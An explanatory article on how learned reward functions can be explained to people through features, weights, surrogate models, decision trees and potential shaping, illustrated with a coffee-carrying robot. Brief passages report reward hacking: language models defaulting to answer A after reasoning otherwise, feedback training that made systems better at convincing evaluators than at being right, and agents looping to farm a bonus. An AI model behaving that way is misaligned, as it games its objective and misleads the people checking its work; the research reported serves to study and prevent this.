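# Explaining learned reward functions to people in terms of simple features

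## What is a learned reward function, and why does it need explaining?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by scoring what they do. The program being trained, called the agent, acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the positions of a robot and everything it might bump into. The agent takes an action, and the environment changes to a new state. A policy is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers over a whole course of behaviour. (Many systems discount the sum by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1.) Training changes the policy, often over many thousands of attempts, to make the return as large as possible.

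In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most useful work has no score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives answering emails and running a business as examples, and notes that the objective of such a task exists only in the intentions of the person who sets it. People are bad at turning those intentions into formulas. They forget things they care about, or they leave a loophole that a capable agent finds. In reward learning, an algorithm instead infers the reward function from what people do or prefer. The result is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, none of which means anything to a reader on its own. The people whose behavior or preferences trained it therefore cannot tell by looking at it whether it matches what they intended.

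### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed good behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for an expert who behaves optimally. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) considered tasks like driving, where people trade off several aims but can't state how much weight they give each one, and assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features. An algorithm of this kind starts with some weights, computes the best behaviour under them, compares it with the demonstrations and adjusts the weights until the two match. Real demonstrators make mistakes, so later methods assume only that they are more likely to choose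 better actions. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning is based on this assumption, and is the most popular version of the method according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

Demonstrations are no use for a task that people can judge but cannot perform, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked for comparisons. People watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. One neural network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions served as rewards for a second network, the policy. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores, connects the rewards to the answers:

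P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) is the total reward over clip A. If both clips have the same total, a person is predicted to prefer A half the time. If A leads by one point, the chance rises to about 73%, and with a lead of three points it is about 95%. The algorithm looks for the reward function that makes people's actual answers as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over all of them. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Each of their experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Developers of language models use the same formula to train reward models, which score written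 answers instead of video clips.

### Features, weights and a robot with a cup

Any readable account of a reward needs a vocabulary, and features supply it. A feature is a measurable property of a situation or a piece of behaviour. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results:

R = w1 f1 + w2 f2 + … + wn fn

When a reward is a weighted sum of features, the features show what counts and the weights show how much. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, use only rewards of this form in their plan for testing explanations on people. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, also choose it, partly because people can interpret it and partly because the weights are easy to fit. Nonlinear relationships can go inside a feature, which is convenient but can hide some of what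 a person needs to understand. For example, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as a measurable stand-in for collisions, but a passenger who reads its weight learns little about collisions until someone explains the connection.

An imaginary robot carries a cup of coffee across an office. Five features, d, c, p, s and t, describe any path it might take. The office's owner has an intended reward, −d − 4c − 2p − 10s, but has never written it down. The robot's learned reward is −d − 2p − 10s − 0.1t.

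| Feature | Intended weight | Learned weight | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d, metres travelled | −1 | −1 | 4 | 6 |
| c, seconds above a laptop | −4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| p, seconds close to a person | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| s, spills | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| t, turns (0 to 10) | 0 | −0.1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total, intended reward** | | | **−12** | **−6** |
| **Total, learned reward** | | | **−4.3** | **−6.5** |

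Path A is short but crosses over a laptop, while path B goes around it. The owner's reward scores B six points higher, but the learned reward scores A 2.2 points higher, so a robot trained well on it carries the coffee over the laptop. The learned reward reverses the choice because it lacks the penalty on c. It also has a stray penalty on t, but this can change a score by at most one point, as much as one metre of path does, so it matters only between paths whose scores are already close.

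Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a similar case, in which a robot had to hold a cup upright and avoid moving it above electronics. The task had about 95 yes-or-no features.

### Why the same data fit many rewards

Even careful teaching could produce the robot's reward. Suppose the owner taught it in rooms without laptops. Then c was zero on every path, so a weight of −4, 0 or +50 on c would have fitted the lessons equally well. Long paths also tend to have more turns, so an algorithm learning from people who avoid long paths may assign a little of the penalty for length to turning.

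A large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. The extreme case is a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour, including the expert's, equally good.

For linear rewards, the ambiguity can be described geometrically. Shi and Knox treat the weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension per feature. Doubling every weight changes no ranking, so only the arrow's direction matters. Each answer to a comparison rules out the directions that disagree with it. Suppose the owner says path B is better than path A. B has two more metres, two more turns and two fewer seconds above the laptop, so the answer implies that the penalties for a metre and a turn add up to no more than the penalty for a second above the laptop. This is true of the intended weights (1 against 4) but not of the learned weights (1.1 against 0),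 so this one question would have exposed the fault. Still, a finite number of answers normally leaves a region of directions rather than a single one, and every set of weights in that region agrees with everything the person has said. Shi and Knox invent pairs of outcomes so that each question cuts the region about in half. The number of questions needed then grows with the number of features and only slowly with the precision required.

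Even unlimited data leaves some ambiguity about the reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity remains for each kind of data. Full knowledge of a perfect expert's policy cannot distinguish between rewards that have the same best actions. Noisy comparisons of whole courses of behaviour narrow the possibilities further, but they do not determine the reward for steps the agent could never reach. They also cannot detect certain changes, known as potential shaping, that alter the reward values without changing how policies rank.

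A judge who sometimes makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. An infallible judge reveals only that B beats A. A judge who errs exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes, with the intended totals of −6 and −12, would pick A about once in 400 trials, and we could infer the six-point gap from that rate. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the assumed pattern of error, and we shouldn't expect real people to follow that pattern so exactly.

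Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot detect a constant added to the reward of every step. Adding two points per step, for example, raises both clips' totals by the same amount, so the predicted preference between them stays the same. But if the task ends when the cup arrives, the extra points give the robot a reason never to deliver it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves more generally that two rewards can imply the same preferences but different best policies.

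All of this assumes that the algorithm knows how people's choices relate to what they want. A person who carries coffee over a laptop may not mind the risk, or may mind it very much but not be paying attention. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an algorithm cannot separate what someone wants from how well they pursue it using behaviour alone, even if it favours simple explanations. The algorithm therefore needs some assumption about how people err that does not come from the data.

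Ambiguity does no harm as long as every candidate reward leads to the same result in use. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the learning took place. But if actions in a new environment have different consequences in enough states, the data may put essentially no limit on the learned reward's values in those states. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, which is a common set-up but not the only one. The practical remedy is to teach in several environments, which for the robot's owner means including a room with a laptop in it.

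### Why inspect the reward as well as the agent

The obvious way to check a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) object that this takes a lot of computation in complex environments, which makes it a slow way to compare several candidate rewards. It also covers only the environments tested. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that the same reward may encourage very different behaviour in a slightly different environment.

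The more serious problem is that bad behaviour can have two sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misspecification, in which the goal people give a system is a poor proxy for the one they intend, from goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The cup robot is also a case of misspecification, because its reward is wrong.

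An agent can misgeneralise even when its reward function is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that gives ten points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

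Language models do something similar. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes small open models trained on multiple-choice mathematics questions in which the right answer was always option A. Every reward given in training was correct. When the options were shuffled at test time, one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A on 99% of questions and got 26% right. The same model got 67% right after training with shuffled options. Some models reached the right number in their reasoning and then picked A. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not learn to do this, so the same correct reward produced different behaviour in different models.

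Training history matters as well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then another, and tested them on pairs of objects. The agents chose consistently enough that a single score per object predicted their choices in about 90% of held-out pairs. A preference for the first target's features often survived training on the second. Shape usually mattered more than colour to these agents, whereas the maze agent of Langosco and colleagues chose the matching colour 89% of the time, and nobody could have inferred either preference from the reward alone.

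These experiments show a limit of explaining rewards, which is that an agent can behave badly even when its reward is correct. They are also the best reason to examine the reward separately, because a faulty reward and a failure to follow a correct one need different repairs. If the robot flies over laptops because its reward has no penalty for doing so, more training will only make it do so more reliably, and the owner needs to supply comparisons that involve laptops. If the penalty is there and the robot ignores it, the owner needs to train it in more varied rooms. The owner cannot tell which fault is present from the robot's path alone. Leike and colleagues count being able to tell them apart as an advantage of learning "what" to achieve separately from "how" to achieve it. Sanneman and Shah suggest that someone who can see the gaps in the robot's grasp of the reward should be able to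 teach it faster, though they offered this as a motivation for experiments, not as a finding.

### Are objectives simpler than behaviour?

A second reason to inspect the reward is that it may be easier to understand than the agent. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) uses an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky. When a friend drives you to the airport through an unfamiliar city, you can predict that you will arrive there without being able to predict a single turn. Michaud and colleagues expect this difference in difficulty to grow, because human objectives should stay about as complicated as they are now while the policies of more capable agents become harder to follow.

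This is only a reasonable expectation. Michaud and colleagues themselves say that human objectives are too complicated to describe by hand, which is why people try to learn them. "Get to the airport" also leaves out most of what a passenger wants from the drive, such as keeping to the right side of the road.

A learned reward is only an attempt to capture an objective, and it can be more complicated than the objective itself. A network can come to rely on whatever predicts reward in its training data. Michaud and colleagues found that a network trained on one Atari game relied on the score display. Jenner and Gleave learned rewards for small grid worlds whose true rewards were very simple, but the learned rewards were still noisy after they removed complexity that doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

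The deepest objection concerns rewards learned from comparisons. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) questions what people judge when they compare two clips. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model on the assumption that people compare the total reward in each clip. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, two clips of two steps each both total −2, so the model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. But if one agent is heading straight for the goal and the other is wandering off, most people will prefer the first. They seem to judge how far each agent falls short of the best it could have done.

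If so, the algorithm is learning something close to the optimal advantage function, which gives the best action in each state a value of zero and every other action a negative value based on how much worse it is. Knox and colleagues show that this function can still work as a reward, and that an error-free version has exactly the same best policies as the true reward. But it is hard for a person to interpret, because the agent can act well just by taking the highest-valued action in each state, without any separate description of the goal. For the cup robot, the function would contain a value for every possible move at every point in the office. An owner who inspected it to find out what the robot was trying to achieve would find only ratings of individual moves.

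## How can a reward function be described in features people understand?

Sanneman and Shah divide explanations of rewards into two kinds. Feature-space explanations list features and their weights, so the owner of the cup robot could read what its reward favours. Policy-space explanations show behaviour, so the owner would watch the robot work and infer what its reward favours.

A robot can demonstrate the best path under its reward, or the worst one as a contrast. In a large environment, a summary can pick out the most important moments, such as those where the best and worst actions lead to very different returns. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) uses pairs of short trajectories that start from the same state, and gives the average reward for each. In its illustration, a car gets +4 for driving straight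 and +2 for swerving, so a viewer might guess that the reward penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane.

Paths A and B would make a similar pair. The path over the laptop gets the higher score, so the owner would see that something is wrong, but not why. The reward function might put no weight on avoiding laptops, or it might put a small weight on that and a larger one on keeping paths short. A list of the weights would show which is true.

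Sanneman and Shah suggest that lists may work best when the reward has a few features that people can interpret. Demonstrations may be better when people can't interpret the features, or can't easily work out from the weights what the robot will do.

### All the weights, some of them, or groups

The most direct explanation is the full list of weights. For the cup robot, it would be −1 per metre, −2 per second close to a person, −10 per spill, −0.1 per turn and 0 per second above a laptop. The zero is the most useful entry because the robot's fault is that it has no penalty for time above a laptop. If the list included only the features that affect the score, the owner would have to notice that laptops were missing.

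Sanneman and Shah point out that full lists of features and weights have drawbacks. People can't reason about very many features at once, and the list for the robot task would have about 95. Even someone who understands every weight may be unable to turn the weights into a plan.

A subset of the features is easier to understand. The three largest weights in the robot's reward belong to spills, closeness to people and distance. Leaving out turns does little harm, but this list also leaves out laptops, and the owner cannot tell whether their weight is zero or just small. The choice of subset also depends on the units. If the robot measured distance in centimetres, its weight would be −0.01 and distance would rank below turns. We could instead rank features by how much they change the scores of typical paths, which doesn't depend on units. But then spills would look unimportant in a robot that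 rarely spills anything, even though the penalty may be why it rarely spills.

Abstractions combine several features into one. Sanneman and Shah planned to define a set of concepts in advance and find their weights by regression. An algorithm can also choose which features to combine. Suppose the owner combines c and p into "seconds near something that coffee could harm". If the two features vary equally and independently across the paths used for the regression, the combined feature gets a weight of −1, the average of 0 and −2. The owner would conclude that the robot avoids people and laptops alike, and would not see the fault.

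Grouping features is safe when their weights are similar or the features always occur together. But to check whether the weights are similar, someone has to look at the separate weights that the grouping was supposed to replace.

### Fitting a simple model to a neural network

A neural network has no weight for metres travelled or seconds near a person, but it scores any path we give it, so we can fit a simpler model, called a surrogate model, to those scores. Suppose the cup robot's reward is a network that computes exactly the learned reward above, but the owner doesn't know this.

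The owner begins by choosing some features, say distance (d) and closeness to people (p). The next step is to collect a sample of paths and have the network score each one. A computer then looks for the two weights that make the total squared error as small as possible:

sum over paths of (R(path) − w_d d − w_p p)²

Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling out, and makes one large error count for more than several small ones. With four paths, the result looks like this:

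| Path | d | p | Spills | Turns | Network's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −4.3 | −4.31 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −6.5 | −6.47 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −7.2 | −7.34 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 | −12.6 | −12.53 |

The best weights are −1.08 per metre and −1.95 per second near a person. The last step is to report how much they leave unexplained. The largest error is 0.14 points, and the squared errors add up to less than 0.1% of the variation in the network's scores. The surrogate has no feature for turns, but longer paths in the sample tend to have more turns, so the weight on distance includes some of the penalty for turns.

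Suppose the robot takes path A again and spills the coffee. The network's score drops to −14.3, while the surrogate's stays at −4.31. None of the four paths included a spill, so the surrogate could have a small error on them and still miss the largest penalty in the reward. The choice of paths therefore matters as much as the choice of features. A sample of the trained robot's own paths shows how the reward scores ordinary use, but may contain few of the accidents the owner most wants to know about.

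When simple features leave much of a learned reward unexplained, that is a warning but not always a problem. Some of the remainder may be potential-based shaping, which changes reward values but not the ranking of policies.

### Decision trees and explanations of single cases

A weighted sum poorly approximates a reward that changes suddenly, such as one that penalises a robot only when it comes within a metre of someone. A decision tree can represent such a reward more easily. It sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is a person less than one metre away?", and gives the same value to every case in the same final group, or leaf.

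In *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos fitted decision trees to a given reward function as surrogates for it. They looked for globally important features, which matter across all the states of the environment, and locally important ones, which matter to the reward in a particular state. This description comes from Michaud and colleagues, who call the work the closest to their own.

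Gini importance and LIME are two tools for describing a reward function in features people understand. Gini importance measures how much a feature's tests help a decision tree separate cases with different values, added up over the whole tree. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one output at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the original model on them, and fits a simple model that gives more weight to the copies closest to the original input. The simple model's weights describe how the original model behaves near that input. Local surrogates like this simple model usually match the original more closely than global ones do, but only near the input being explained.

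Russell and Santos claimed that if the local and global rankings of features agree well, people can trust those features as an explanation of the reward. This test seems too lenient. Both rankings depend on simplified models, and if those models lack the same feature, the rankings may agree and both be wrong. Disagreement can also be harmless. Distance may be the only thing that affects a robot's reward in an empty corridor, while closeness to people matters most in a crowded room. Michaud and colleagues object to using a simplified model at all, because it may miss failures in the reward function. They prefer to examine the learned network directly.

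### Learning a readable reward from the start

If we train the agent on a reward function that people can read, we don't need a surrogate to explain it, so the explanation can't be an inaccurate copy. However, a readable reward function may capture what people want less accurately than a neural network would.

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned decision trees from people's comparisons of behaviour. Their algorithm first gives each course of behaviour a total score that fits the comparisons. These don't identify which steps produced the score, so the algorithm divides it equally among all of them. The reward for a leaf is the average share of the steps that fall into it. The algorithm keeps splitting leaves to fit the scores better, then removes tests that add too little accuracy to justify a larger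 tree.

The method was tested on four simulated tasks with 600 to 620 comparisons each, or about an hour of human time. When a computer answered the comparisons using the true reward, agents trained on the trees matched an agent trained on the true reward in two tasks and did slightly worse in the other two. With answers from 62 people, the method worked well for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum but failed to produce the right behaviour in a maze and a driving task.

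The driving failure shows why a readable reward is useful. The car was supposed to reach a randomly placed goal, but it sometimes made no move towards it. The reward tree, which had only eight leaves, correctly gave the highest reward for being very close to the goal. But farther away, it penalised the car for leaving a narrow corridor and, inside the corridor, favoured facing away from the goal. Bewley and Lecue traced the problem to the training examples. The car always started out facing right, so in most successful runs the goal was to the right and the car drove straight ahead. The algorithm had treated a common feature of successful runs as part of the task. One late run was among the top 10% by learned reward even though the car drove straight ahead with the goal behind it.

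Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, measured how much performance trees lose compared with neural networks. They used three flight tasks in a simulator, with up to 1,000 comparisons per task, again answered by a computer that knew the true reward. The table shows medians over ten repeats, where 0 means an agent did as well as one with direct access to the true reward, and 1 means it did no better than acting at random.

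| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation with a plane on a straight course | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase a plane that turns at random | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land on a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 |

(A negative number means that the agent did slightly better with the learned reward, perhaps because it was easier to learn from.)

The trees had around 20 leaves and never performed much worse than the networks. They did worst on the formation task, which had the simplest true reward, a linear one. A tree can only approximate a steady slope with a series of steps, so a simple reward can need a complicated tree. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap between trees and networks shrinks as the true reward becomes more complex and nonlinear, but say this needs further experiments. If they are right, a designer should choose the readable form to suit the task. For example, the cup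 robot's penalty of one point per metre suits a weighted sum, while a minimum safe altitude suits a tree.

The best tree for the chase task had 17 leaves, and the researchers could compare it with the true reward line by line. It contained the correct altitude limit of 50, below which the true reward is strongly negative, but not the ideal following distance of 20. Its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. An engineer who doubts a value in the tree can look up the answers that produced it. For example, the low reward for flying below the limit came from 30 time steps in four flights. In all 49 comparisons between one of these flights and a flight that had visited the neighbouring leaf but stayed above the limit, the answer favoured the second flight.

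*Reward Learning with Trees* used answers from a computer instead of people, and the trees still performed well when the researchers added errors to about 20% of those answers. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) trains the whole tree at once, in much the same way as a neural network, instead of adding one test at a time. It reports that agents trained on the tree's rewards often perform about as well as agents trained on neural network rewards.

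### Rewards written as code

More recent work uses language models to write the reward as a computer program. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model some expert demonstrations and some random behaviour, and asks it for Python functions that score the expert's states higher than the random ones. The system tests each function, shows the model the states that the function scored wrongly, and asks for a better version. It keeps the best functions and repeats the process. In some tasks it also trains an agent on the best function and adds the agent's behaviour to the examples that should score low, which exposes loopholes in the function.

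In BabyAI, a set of simulated maze tasks, the method used only eight demonstrations per task, compared with 2,000 for a standard method that trains a neural network to tell expert behaviour from the agent's. Agents trained on the code usually did at least as well as agents trained by the standard method, and often as well as agents trained on the true reward. One exception was a task that involved opening matching doors, where agents succeeded 35% of the time with the code and 79% with the true reward.

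The method saves human effort but requires more computing, with about 2,000 calls to a language model for each of four simulated robot tasks. It also did worse than the neural network methods on the most complicated robot, a humanoid, when those methods had 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues think the language model struggled with the long lists of numbers describing the humanoid's state, and they expect neural networks to remain better at handling raw images.

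A reward function written as code doesn't need a fixed list of features, because the program can define its own from whatever the state contains. But the program can be long, and a robot's owner may not read Python. The experiments measured how well the code trained agents and how often the program reused its own functions, but not whether people understood it.

### Teaching a robot a new feature

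Readable reward functions often depend on features that a designer wrote in advance. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) instead let people teach features to a robot arm that carries a cup near a laptop. A person gives a "feature trace" by guiding the arm from a position where the feature is strongest to one where it is weakest. To teach "too close to the laptop", for example, the person starts with the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems safe.

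A trace provides a lot of data because every earlier position should have a higher feature value than every later one. A trace with 31 positions, about the average in the experiments, gives 465 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns to predict the order of each pair using the same kind of formula as the Bradley-Terry model, but with feature values instead of rewards. Training also pushes all starting positions towards the same high value and all end positions towards the same low one. Once the robot has the features, it learns a weight for each from demonstrations or corrections.

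Experts could teach simple features, such as distance from the laptop, with as few as four traces, but more complicated features needed more. Twelve people new to the method taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were much closer in quality to the experts' than to random ones. All twelve had technical backgrounds. The researchers also told them which features to teach, so we don't know from this study whether people would recognise on their own that a feature was missing.

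When the robot lacked only one feature, teaching it that feature gave a more accurate reward than training a neural network directly on demonstrations. This held even when novices taught the feature in the simulator and the network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. When novices taught every feature, the advantage was no longer reliable. Bobu and colleagues partly attribute this to the difficulty of moving a three-dimensional arm with a mouse, and expect better results with a real arm.

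A taught feature comes with a name and a weight, but a neural network still computes it. If the owner reads "−4 for being close to a laptop", the explanation is only as accurate as the network's measure of closeness. Some features are also hard to teach by moving a robot's arm. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort.

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) builds a reward model for language models from concepts such as helpfulness and correctness. Labelling every concept for every pair of answers would be too expensive, so the algorithm requests the labels expected to be most informative.

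### When a feature is missing from the list

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) names three sources of features for a robot's reward. Designers can write them, algorithms can learn them, or a language model can suggest them from a description of the task. Researchers can also extract features from inside a reward model, as *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) does for language models. Extracted features have no names, so someone has to look at examples and decide what each one means.

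A feature on the list can still have the wrong weight if the lessons never involve it, as in the rooms without laptops. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* uses statistical patterns in the teaching data to detect such features, then directs people's attention to them when collecting comparisons. But it needs an existing list of candidate features, so it can't flag laptops if nobody thought to include them.

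Bobu and colleagues give a robot a way to detect that its list of features is incomplete. When a person pushes the robot's arm off its path, the robot works out how the push changed the features it knows about, then calculates the smallest push that would have changed them the same way. If the real push was much larger, the person was probably trying to change something else. Suppose the robot knows only about distance and people, and its owner shoves the arm sideways around a laptop. The shove makes the path longer and moves the arm no farther from anyone, so the known features explain it poorly. The robot's confidence in its list falls below a set threshold, and it asks the owner to teach it a new feature.

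A robot that doesn't notice it is missing a feature will explain a person's behaviour with the features it has. Bobu and colleagues point out that after one demonstration of moving a cup around a laptop, a robot might conclude that the person likes curved paths.

The same thing can happen when we explain a reward that already exists. Suppose the owner fits a surrogate to the cup robot's network using only two features, distance and seconds above a laptop, and someone is sitting at every laptop in the sample. Each second above a laptop is then also a second close to a person, which lowers the score by two points. The surrogate gives laptops a weight of about −2 and fits the network's scores almost perfectly. The owner would conclude that the robot avoids laptops, though less strongly than it should. But the robot avoids only the people using them, and it will carry coffee over a laptop once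 its user leaves the room.

The owner can't detect this problem from the small error, because the two features are interchangeable in that sample. Adding closeness to people to the list would not help by itself, since the regression could split the penalty between the two features in any proportion. The owner also needs to score some paths over unattended laptops.

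## What can be left out of a reward function without changing what it asks for?

Some parts of a reward function can be removed without changing how it ranks policies, even though the reward values change. Removing them is an exact simplification. Other simplifications are approximate. If we leave the penalty for turns out of the cup robot's reward, the ranking of two similar paths may be reversed. Fitting a surrogate model can also change rankings, on a larger scale. An approximate explanation can still be good, but we need to know how wrong it can be.

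### Potential shaping

Designers often give an agent extra reward for making progress, so that it doesn't have to find the goal by chance. Potential shaping does this in a way that cancels out over a whole course of behaviour. We give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. The reward r for a move from s to s' then becomes

r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

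where γ is the discount factor. Any state in which the task ends must have a potential of zero.

Suppose an agent has to go from A to B and from B to a goal, with γ = 0.5. The only reward is 1 for the last step. Let the potentials be −2 at A, −1 at B and 0 at the goal. The reward for the step from A to B is now 0 + 0.5 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.5, and the reward for the step from B to the goal is 1 + 0.5 × 0 − (−1) = 2. The return from A rises by 2, from 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to 1.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5.

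Every other behaviour that starts at A also gains exactly 2. If the agent waits at A for one step before setting off, its return goes from 0.25 to 2.25. If it waits forever, its return goes from 0 to 2, because it now earns 1 per step and the discounted sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … is 2.

To see why, add up the discounted shaping terms over T steps. The potential of every state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

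(γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + … = γ^T Φ(sT) − Φ(s0)

If the task ends, Φ(sT) is zero, and if it goes on forever, γ^T shrinks to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s0) remains, which depends only on where the agent starts. The choice of policy doesn't affect this term, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The argument doesn't depend on how the environment responds to the agent's actions, so it holds in every environment with the same states and discount factor.

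Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved the converse, that any added term other than potential shaping will change the best policies for some reward in some environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the converse applies when we assume nothing more about the environment or the reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best policies unchanged.

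The exact form of a bonus therefore matters. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross small grids with a bonus for every step that brought them closer to the goal, but no matching penalty for moving away. An agent could collect this bonus repeatedly by going back and forth. None of the 20 agents learned the task, and in almost all their test runs they went round in loops. An explanation that treated the bonus as a hint and left it out would omit what the agents were pursuing.

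Even adding a constant to the reward can change which behavior is best. As we saw with the cup robot, two extra points per step can give it a reason never to deliver the coffee. With γ = 0.99, a potential of −200 in every state except the end adds 0.99 × (−200) + 200 = 2 points to each ordinary step, but it also adds 200 points to the final step. Without those 200 points, the constant does not cancel.

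### Searching for the most readable version

Shaping can make a simple reward function hard to understand. Someone who sees the agent in the chain earn a point for each step it waits at A might think the reward function encourages waiting. The table shows the reward for every possible move under three equivalent reward functions.

| Move | Original | Potentials −2, −1, 0 | Potentials 0.5, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
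| A to B | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B to goal | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wait at A | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Wait at B | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| **Total size, ignoring signs** | **1** | **5** | **1.5** |

The potentials 0.5, 1 and 0 are the best returns the agent can get from each state. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that using a policy's returns as potentials turns the reward into that policy's advantage function. These potentials are the returns of the best policy, so the last column is the optimal advantage function, which Knox and colleagues consider hard for people to interpret.

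Jenner and Gleave search for the equivalent reward that is easiest to read. Their algorithm can work with any learned reward as long as it can get the score for any move. It adjusts the potentials in many small steps, each of which lowers a measure of how hard the reward is to read. One measure is the average size of the reward, which favours sparse rewards that are close to zero almost everywhere. In the chain, no choice of potentials gives a lower average than the original reward. Another measure is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. Since neither measure captures everything that makes a reward readable, Jenner and Gleave suggest showing people the best result for each and letting them choose.

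Tests of the method used a 10 by 10 grid with simple true rewards, such as 1 on a goal square and 0 everywhere else. The method recovered something close to these rewards after they had been disguised by shaping, whether with the distance to the goal or with random potentials. It was much less successful with learned rewards, which stayed noisy. The goal square tended to be easier to see in rewards learned from simulated comparisons, while those learned from demonstrations were even further from the true rewards.

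The results were better in mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill. Jenner and Gleave plotted the learned reward over time as an expert drove. Their method made the plots much simpler, though they were still noisy. It helped most when the simulated comparisons favoured progress towards the goal, as people's comparisons often do. The sparse versions were clearer than the smooth ones.

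Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise is probably real error in the learned rewards. If a learned reward were just the true reward with shaping added, some set of potentials would remove the shaping, and the algorithm should find it. It did so for the rewards they shaped by hand. In mountain car, for example, it recovered the true reward, apart from a constant, in two of three cases.

This reasoning is most convincing for the grid, where the algorithm had a separate potential for every square and could undo any shaping. In mountain car, a small neural network often had to represent the potentials. The algorithm simplified the third hand-shaped reward there but did not fully recover the original, so some of the noise in the learned mountain car rewards could be shaping that it missed.

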